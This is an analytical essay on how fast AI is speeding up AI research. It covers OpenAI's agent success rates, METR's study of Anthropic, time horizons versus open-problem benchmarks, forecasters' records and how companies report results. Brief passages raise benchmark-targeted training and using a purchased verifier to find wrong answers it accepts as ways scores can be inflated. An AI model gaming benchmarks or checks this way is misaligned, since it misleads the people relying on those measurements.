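OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Both the classifications and the times are estimates. The November study counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results in the first two rows below. The last row is calculated by drawing METR's logistic curve through the two rates for each month, with each rate placed at the geometric midpoint of its time band.

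| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which agents would succeed half the time | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months. That horizon is still about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured for public models on tasks with checkable answers.

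The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September is defined as handling work that would take a skilled person up to several days, but the definition does not include a success rate. Extending the October curve to a task of three working days gives the agents about a one-in-six chance of finishing without help, though this extrapolates well beyond eight hours. The definition also allows for help, since people direct the system's work. In the September study, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An agent can therefore meet the definition and still need a researcher's attention on most of its longer tasks.

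The sessions the classifier leaves out matter more than its errors. In September OpenAI excluded every session whose outcome was uncertain. If the November study did the same, and a third of the outcomes were uncertain, then with a measured rate of 46% the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The missing sessions are also unlikely to be a random sample. The most ill-defined work is the most likely to be excluded, because an agent's advice on which experiment to run next may never be clearly shown to be right or wrong, whereas a bug fix either works or doesn't.

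### How the choice of tasks distorts the trend

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as they learn what agents are good at. In the November study, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers delegate equal numbers of both kinds, the overall success rate is 52%. If they later delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 68%, even though the agents have not improved. A shift like this may have happened, because monitoring was one of the categories in which agent use grew most noticeably between January and August.

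The bias can also make improvement look smaller than it is, because researchers give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Reporting the rates separately by task length removes part of this effect. However, a three-hour task in October may come with vaguer instructions than a three-hour task in March, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement.

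OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving the October agents a saved random sample of the March requests, along with the code as it stood in March. The tasks would then be the same in both months. Even without such a sample, the doubling of the success rate in seven months is hard to attribute entirely to researchers choosing easier work, since the rate for longer tasks nearly tripled while researchers were becoming more ambitious.

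### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR studied the speed of progress at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

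Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. Outsiders can examine the benchmark analysis but cannot check much of the rest.

### How to compute an acceleration

The benchmark analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It plots each model's score against its date, picks a date when the trend may have changed, and fits a straight line on either side of it. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

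Estimates of how much progress has sped up can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's figures from the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, more than four times as fast. But Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the higher estimate depends mostly on a single jump.

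METR had newer models to work with. It dated the internal ones by when most employees could use them, and it compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 until then. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report these estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
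| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. They determine how many points a model gains when it goes from solving 80% of a test to solving 90%. Lewis's objection that the steps on these scales are not equal in size therefore matters in practice, because Anthropic's progress either barely accelerated or nearly tripled in speed, depending on the scale.

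The ratio also depends on the earlier growth rate. In the April figures, an earlier rate of 20 points a year instead of 15.5 would have reduced the acceleration from 1.86 to 1.44. METR considers two explanations for why its estimate is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so that some of the later growth was only the scores catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable.

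All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks, including METR's overall judgment, which draws on more than benchmark results. AECI combines benchmark results, so it has much the same limitations as the tests it might be used to validate. If a company's models improve on both contest problems and AECI, that may only show that the two sets of checkable tasks reward similar skills.

### What else could make progress faster

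A faster trend does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index also sped up, by 90%, in April 2024, when AI systems could do little research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins just before April 2024, so the recent acceleration is on top of the earlier one.

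A single very large model can also look like an acceleration. Training a much bigger model brings gains forward, and progress then returns to its old rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers this explanation for Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and may have been about five times as large. The unreleased models that METR included make this explanation less likely, because their scores continued the faster trend.

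METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring during the baseline period, so hiring could explain the acceleration only if staff numbers grew faster than before.

METR estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now exactly twice as fast, then by this estimate it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. The 80% is a judgment rather than a calculation, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for the attribution are redacted.

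Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. His argument concerns the computing that researchers use to test ideas, which is separate from the computing for the final training run. In the model he uses, progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to double their computing power too, and part of the gain then comes from the extra computing power.

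Whether to subtract the part of the gain due to extra chips depends on the purpose of the estimate. Anthropic may have added the chips because AI had made them more useful, so a history of the company could count the whole gain as an effect of AI. Someone predicting what the same models would do for a laboratory with few spare chips should count only the 46%. However, Tadepalli is inferring the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw the company's records.

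Training aimed at benchmarks would raise the scores without improving the models as much at anything else. METR acknowledges that this could have inflated its estimate. To rule this out, testers would need to run both old and new models on tasks that no developer had seen.

### Why a twelvefold speed-up is compatible with twofold progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated how much the company's best internal model sped up their work, and the average answer was about 12 times. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a more formal survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken them without help.

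Even an accurate answer would not show how fast the company is progressing. Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and the other half waiting for training runs. If the work goes 12 times faster and the waiting stays the same, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of its former time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Cotra estimates in the other direction, starting with a doubling of overall progress and working out how much faster researchers would have to work. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, a factor of four to nine. Cotra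 raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Ten is close to the staff's answer of 12, but other conversions differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up needed for twofold progress at about five. It disputes an earlier statement by Anthropic that the required speed-up was about ten times what the company had observed, which would make it about 40. If the right number could be anywhere from five to 40, the polls neither confirm nor contradict METR's estimate.

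### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

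At the start of November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. Anthropic said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, which the policy allows, and is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of how much research Claude was already doing in November. METR's estimate does not establish whether observed progress had met the threshold either, although Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes that it had. The policy refers to overall progress, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The baselines also differ, so if Anthropic had one especially fast stretch before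 AI was of much help, progress could be twice the average of METR's baseline period but less than twice the rate during that stretch.

### What people still decide

There is much less evidence on autonomy. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks at Anthropic independently, though Brinsa reports that staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because the coding alone would have taken a day or two, and that with AI people now try far more of them. In this account, the researcher still decides which ideas to try.

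At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand or stop a project. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This fits the other evidence, but tokens are a poor measure of decisions because a researcher can abandon a direction in one sentence, while an agent may need thousands of lines of code to pursue the next.

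Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. The result will depend heavily on what they count. In the Grothendieck constant project, the researchers gave about 40 instructions while the system made 2,091 calls to its reasoning model, so AI did 98% of the work by number of steps. But one of those instructions set the project on the way to its main result. A company would learn more about autonomy by recording which human instructions changed the course of a project than by counting only the share of the work.

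## Which tests better predict automated AI research

A test predicts automated AI research if its scores today help forecast how much of the work AI will do later. Checking this requires test scores from one date and a measured outcome from a later one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed outcomes, and these outcomes cover a short time. OpenAI gives its agents' success rates for March and October 2026. METR compared about a year of progress at Anthropic with the period before it.

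Two dates are too few to rank the tests. Time horizons, FrontierMath scores and the number of open problems AI had solved all rose between March and October, and so did OpenAI's success rates. Any two quantities that rise between the same two dates are perfectly correlated, so the calendar date would have predicted OpenAI's results just as well.

Companies whose models have different strengths would make a better comparison. Claude models have tended to be better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general ability would suggest. If software tests are the better predictor, Anthropic should automate its research sooner than an equally capable rival with stronger mathematics. METR's estimate that progress sped up more at Anthropic than across all developers fits this prediction. But these figures measure how fast models improve on benchmarks, and the companies also differ in staff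 and chips. For now, the choice between the tests depends on how closely each resembles AI research and how accurate the forecasters who relied on each have been.

### Three parts of AI research

Some AI research can be checked quickly by measurement. An engineer who rewrites a training program can time it, and one who changes the training method can see within hours whether a small model's loss (its average prediction error) goes down. Other work is harder to check. A change that helps a small model may not help one a thousand times larger, and finding out may occupy much of the company's hardware for weeks. The rest depends on judgment, such as deciding which of a dozen ideas gets the hardware, or when to drop a project.

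Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, similarly sorts real tasks by how easy they are to check. Writing a fast version of a precisely specified architecture and testing prompts against a good benchmark are both easy to check. Tuning a full-scale training run usually isn't, because only expensive experiments can show whether a change was safe. Greenblatt is unsure about building the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound. He concludes that not much current AI research is both easy to check and doable without new ideas.

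When a task is easy to check, companies can train models on it and an agent can test its work as it goes. The agent can write a set of tests and spend days improving its program against them, so most of its mistakes don't affect the final result. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and the AI appeared to complete 3 to 12 months of that work. He also gave it a hard AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised. The results were just as easy to check, but the AI made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas and choosing among them.

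The need for new ideas is therefore a separate source of difficulty, and it is where the two kinds of test differ most.

| Part of AI research | Closest existing test | How the work differs from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check, few new ideas needed | METR's time-horizon tasks | Real projects have unwritten requirements |
| Fast check, new idea needed | Open problems marked by Lean or a verifier | Progress can come in small steps, while a proof is accepted or rejected |
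| Slow or costly check | Time-horizon tasks, loosely | Each failed attempt uses scarce hardware |
| Judgment | METR's judgment tasks | The value of a decision may take months to appear |

### The case for open-problem tests

Open-problem tests have a high ceiling. Models have reached the top of the Olympiad and FrontierMath Tier 4, and METR has had to replace tasks that became too easy. But 51 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were still unsolved at the end of October, and mathematicians can supply harder ones. Open problems also put the system in a researcher's position because they have no known answers, just as an engineer looking for a better training method doesn't know whether one exists.

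Cotra suggests that hard open problems may also test a kind of sustained thought that longer software tasks would miss. Several people can split a month-long software project, and projects that take years are nearly always split. A year-long software task may therefore be a collection of tasks of a few weeks each, and agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might finish it by dividing the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. But a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be doing one of the few tasks that really are a year long.

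The main objection is that one success in many attempts is enough in mathematics but not in running a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra had a 3% success rate on the Erdős conjectures, but each solution cost only about $10,000 because a failed attempt cost at most a few hundred dollars and Lean filtered out the failures. If each attempt were a million-dollar training experiment, the same success rate would mean spending about $33 million per success.

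Limited hardware also makes the choice of experiments more important. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and 3% of its ideas would work. Choosing at random gives three successes, while a researcher whose choices work 15% of the time gets 15. To match that by choosing at random, the laboratory would need five times as much hardware. Greenblatt similarly writes that using expensive resources more efficiently than the best experts amounts to having their research taste. He thought AI was at least several years from that at the rate of progress in early 2026.

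It is also unclear how much invention either activity needs. When Epoch AI described its open-problem benchmark, it noted that AI's best mathematical results up to then had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory would be a significant step. As Greenblatt understands it, much progress in AI also comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a lot. If so, a test of invention measures something AI companies may not need much more of, and poor scores on it would be little reason to expect automation to come late.

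### The case for time horizons

METR's tasks are closer to AI research than mathematics problems are, since most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR counts every failure in its results, and its repeated measurements form a trend that can be extended to forecast when AI will reach a given level. A list of solved conjectures doesn't provide such a trend, because there is no common scale for comparing Erdős problems with the Riemann hypothesis.

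The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used horizons in this way. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats the horizon trend as the best single piece of evidence about when coding will be automated. It counts coding as automated once a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

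Four months later the group was looking for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in about nine months and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22, so the choice between them moves the forecast date by 13 months. Forecasters also disagree about whether growth will become faster than exponential, which could change the date even more.

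The group now prefers to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The method finds how long uplift minus one takes to double. A rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2, for example, is one doubling, because uplift minus one goes from 0.5 to 1. This measure is much closer to the outcome than any test score, but someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

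A horizon measured on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of horizons on other kinds. Greenblatt estimated that in early 2026, horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas were about 20 times longer than METR's. He had expected them to be about four times longer. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated that horizons were a half to a third as long as METR's.

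### A 27-hour horizon and a 46% success rate

The November figures suggest a larger gap. Kinniment and colleagues measured the 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

The contrast is real but smaller than it looks. METR's curves are fairly flat, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't imply near-certain success on a three-hour task. If the new curve is as steep as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 77% of tasks in the middle of the shorter band. The next table also shows what to expect if METR's testers, who are new to each task, need three times as long as employees who know the project.

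| OpenAI's estimate of human time | Expected from a 27-hour horizon | Expected if newcomers need three times as long | OpenAI's agents, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 77% | 65% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 70% | 56% | 35% |

Unfamiliarity of that size would explain about 40% of the gap. Other differences could explain more of it. METR's 27-hour figure is for the best public models, while OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker or cheaper ones for some jobs. OpenAI also counted only work completed without human intervention, so a useful session could count as a failure if the researcher changed the instructions halfway through.

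One difference works in the opposite direction. Researchers decide what to delegate, and if they keep the unsuitable tasks for themselves, agents would do even worse on a random sample of the company's work. These effects are too uncertain to subtract, so the gap doesn't measure how much cleaner METR's tasks are.

Horizons predicted the rate of improvement better than open-problem tests did. A curve fitted to OpenAI's success rates gives an internal horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two hours 15 minutes in October. In March, METR's published trend for models since 2023 was a doubling every 131 days. Applied to the March figure, that trend would have predicted about two hours 35 minutes for October, which is close to the fitted value. The faster trend for models since 2024 would have predicted almost four and a half hours. This is only one comparison, and the horizons at both ends are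 rough estimates, but open-problem tests don't allow even one because none of them ran on the same problems in March and October.

### What forecasters relied on

The record of named forecasters is another kind of evidence, because they had to decide which results to take seriously before they knew the outcome.

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. Extending the growth from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might be faster, and gave a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and Cotra had raised the guess to over 100 hours.

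Cotra also made ten forecasts about AI achievements, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas, and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). In mathematics, AI had met the easier milestone by solving the hardest Olympiad problem. Cotra judged that it had also met the spirit of the harder one, writing a paper fit for a top journal, though several people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but AI was still far from able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

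Overall, the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted. But she did not automatically raise her probability of extreme outcomes, such as AI replacing a company's researchers, partly because she had chosen milestones that are easy to specify, and such milestones favour AI. METR's study of Anthropic affected her views far more. In November she called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

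Greenblatt has also relied on software. In August 2025, his *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used the doubling time of METR's horizons, then about 135 days, down from 185 the year before, to argue that progress was only somewhat faster than usual. In early 2026 he almost doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He cited better coding models than he had expected, his own trials with large projects and an expected increase in training compute, but not mathematical discoveries. He was still too cautious about the near future. According to Mowshowitz, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's estimates imply that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by the autumn.

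In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Most forecasters had expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track. Mathematics was his worst miss. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, and it solved one in September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were even further off, with a median date of about 2054.

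Todd's scores show how well people predicted the tests, not how well the tests predict research. They do show that people can forecast a test score well and still be very wrong about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so a correct forecast of FrontierMath would not have prepared him for Navier–Stokes.

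The AI Futures Project changed its mind the most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August the group shortened its timelines only slightly. After METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate the same speed-up of 1.7 times. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed-up by November.

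All the update's contributors now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI researchers will become good enough for a company to prefer them to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached this conclusion in several ways:

- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
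- Extending the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives July or December 2027, depending on the starting assumption.
- Keeping only those runs of their forecasting model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

None of these methods uses a solved conjecture, and any mathematics they use comes from the benchmarks in the ECI. The forecasts can't be scored yet, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the METR study influenced several of them.

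All of these forecasters underestimated something, but their errors about AI research have a common source. They had to estimate both how capable the models would become and how much those models would speed up a company's work. Neither horizons nor open-problem scores measure that speed-up. OpenAI warned in September that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress below the growth in its measures of activity. At Anthropic, the speed-up was much larger than the forecasters had expected.

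### Whether a proved theorem should change a forecast

There is a good argument that mathematics deserved more weight than these forecasters gave it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that when AI models reached gold-medal scores in 2025, this didn't necessarily mean that AI would make important advances in research mathematics. But mathematicians who tried the models soon found that the models could help with new results. The gap between FrontierMath and real discoveries then turned out to be smaller than Todd expected. After these two surprises, a prediction that skill in mathematics won't carry over to AI research also deserves some doubt.

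The timing supports this argument. AI mathematics was ahead of forecasts in the summer, and AI research at Anthropic turned out to be ahead of them in November. Someone who had treated the summer's theorems as a sign of faster general progress would have made a better forecast in August than the AI Futures Project did.

But the earlier surprises were both in mathematics, where companies can train on answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review's coverage of METR's update, says the central question is whether progress carries over to work without such checks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said in that coverage that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The timing argument would also have led the same person to expect rapid progress everywhere, yet Cotra found logistics and video only roughly on schedule.

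How much a proof should change a forecast of automated AI research depends on how much more likely the proof is if automation is close than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of automation by the end of 2028, or odds of 3 to 7. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 is twice as likely if automation comes by then as if it doesn't, the odds become 6 to 7 and the probability rises to 46%. If the proof is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 34%.

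The right ratio depends on why the person expected automation to take so long. Someone who believed AI could only repeat what people had already worked out should use a high ratio, because the proof contradicts that belief. Someone who thought scarce hardware or poor research taste would cause the delay should use a ratio close to one, because Claude needed no large experiments for the proof and did not have to come up with the question, which dates from 1859.

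### Grades for each part of AI research

| Part of AI research | Time horizons | Open-problem tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fast numerical check | Good | Fair, and better than horizons where a new algorithm is needed |
| Slow or costly check | Fair | Poor |
| Judgment | Poor | Poor |

The first row is the most certain. Making code faster or building a research tool resembles METR's tasks, and the trend in horizons roughly matched the improvement at OpenAI. The level of the horizon is less reliable than the trend, because a single horizon can't reflect differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, were about three times as likely to succeed at monitoring training runs as at writing code to serve models. Open-problem tests are more useful for predicting work on new algorithms. Claude's method for 3-SAT is perhaps the closest a mathematical result has come to AI research, but its proof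 concerns the number of steps for very large inputs, and a training algorithm has to be fast on real chips.

Horizons are rated "fair" for work that is slow or expensive to check, mainly because running a large experiment still involves a lot of ordinary software engineering. Neither kind of test measures whether a system can learn much from few experiments. A better test would give an agent and a group of experts the same small number of training runs and compare how much each improved a model. The budget in FrontierMath Erdős is a start, but it limits how long the system can think rather than how many expensive experiments it can run.

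A longer time horizon or another solved conjecture should hardly change a forecast of AI's research judgment, because somebody else chose the task. METR's few judgment tasks are the closest test. Until there are more, the best evidence is which decisions people at AI companies still make themselves. If most progress comes from routine research, as Greenblatt believes, weak judgment may delay full automation without preventing a large speed-up before then. In that case, the trend in time horizons would predict the speed-up better than it would predict when companies will no longer need human researchers.

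## How AI companies should report each kind of result

AI companies' announcements often omit facts the companies already have, such as how many problems a model failed to solve or which period a speed-up refers to. The facts a reader needs depend on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What the company should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Contest score | Who marked the proofs, the time allowed, the cost and the number of attempts per problem | NVIDIA's Olympiad system began with 384 attempts at each problem, while a student hands in one |
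| Score on known-answer problems | Who has the answers and who paid for the test | A model that has seen the answers can recall them |
| Solved open problem | Every problem attempted, the budget, the prompts, all human help, the search for earlier solutions and the state of the proof | Without the failures there is no success rate, and without the search an old result can pass for a new one |
| Time horizon | The confidence interval, the horizon at 80% success and the mix of tasks | METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success but only 63 minutes for 80% |
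| Faster research inside the company | What sped up, compared with when, which tasks or staff the figure leaves out, and what the company withheld | Staff can work 12 times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast |

OpenAI's announcements in the autumn of 2026 show how much difference such facts make. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Outsiders had no proofs to check until 6 October, when OpenAI released the manuscripts and the number of problems attempted, about 4,000. It withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

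The cost is still hard to work out. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Alex Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. But ChatGPT Pro is a subscription, so three hours of use has no fixed price. A reader would also need to know what OpenAI spent on the roughly 3,600 problems that led to no released result.

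Even a complete list of problems can mislead if readers don't know what counts as a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously solved. On one problem, it disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the version with a third definition remains open. A company could accurately report either nine statements or four problems, so it should publish the exact statements along with the total.

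### Who pays for the tests

OpenAI paid for Tiers 1 to 4 of FrontierMath and is so far the only buyer of access to the verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI sells this access to anyone, to help pay the mathematicians who contribute problems. Epoch AI alone owns the Open Problems test, and the answers can't leak because nobody has them.

A company that buys a verifier could use it to sort through thousands of candidate solutions, to score answers automatically in training, or to look for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. There is no evidence that OpenAI has looked for such wrong answers, and using a verifier to find a real solution is legitimate. But having the verifier is still an advantage over a rival that has to email its solutions to Epoch AI. When a company reports results on these problems, it should disclose whether it had the verifiers, just as it should disclose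 access to the answers of a known-answer test.

### Two scales for a mathematical result

Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rating every AI-assisted result on two scales, inspired by the standard levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The first scale measures autonomy. At level H, people supply the core mathematics and AI helps with tasks such as literature searches or routine proofs. At level C, both contribute something essential. At level A, AI produces the core mathematics without essential human help.

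The second scale, from 0 to 4, is for mathematical significance, whoever produced the result. Google DeepMind's own results fill only part of the grid:

| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or student exercise | – | – | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty, too little for a research paper | – | – | Erdős problem 1051 |
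| 2: publishable in a research journal | Two papers, on arithmetic volumes and on decision algorithms | Two papers, on independent sets and on a generalisation of problem 1051 | A paper on eigenweights |
| 3: major advance, published in one of the top five journals | – | – | – |
| 4: landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | – | – | – |

The eigenweights paper, rated A2, shows how the scheme works. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry, and mathematicians had been able to calculate only some of them. Feng and colleagues document the work on a "human-AI interaction card", which lists each side's contributions in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. People asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of three families of groups in turn, and it answered correctly each time.

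The card for the paper on independent sets shows, in a few lines, a less familiar division of labour. Aletheia outlined a proof and supplied its crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details, replacing some arguments with simpler ones. The work might look mostly human if measured by hours or pages, even though the strategy came from the AI.

The scales have two gaps. A result can reach level A even if people posed the question, so the highest rating doesn't mean the AI carried out a whole research project autonomously. Failures also don't affect the rating. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider test on research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them. A company that reports an "A2" should therefore also report how many problems it tried.

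The scheme has otherwise held up well. In March 2026 Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture two months later was probably A3 by their definitions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be C4, because Levent Alpöge and Claude both supplied essential ideas.

### Credit for joint work

Until September 2026, Epoch AI labelled a problem on its list as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and as solved by humans otherwise. On 11 August it credited people with the polynomial for the group M23. One of the people involved had said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the 668-row Hadamard matrix, which a researcher at Anthropic had attributed to three people and Claude. The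 two collaborations received opposite labels largely because the participants had described them differently.

On 16 September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Epoch suggests that analysts who need a two-way split count these as AI solutions. The rule is sensible, but it lets a problem move from the human column to the AI column without any new mathematics. Anyone who plots the number of problems solved by AI should use the same rule for every date.

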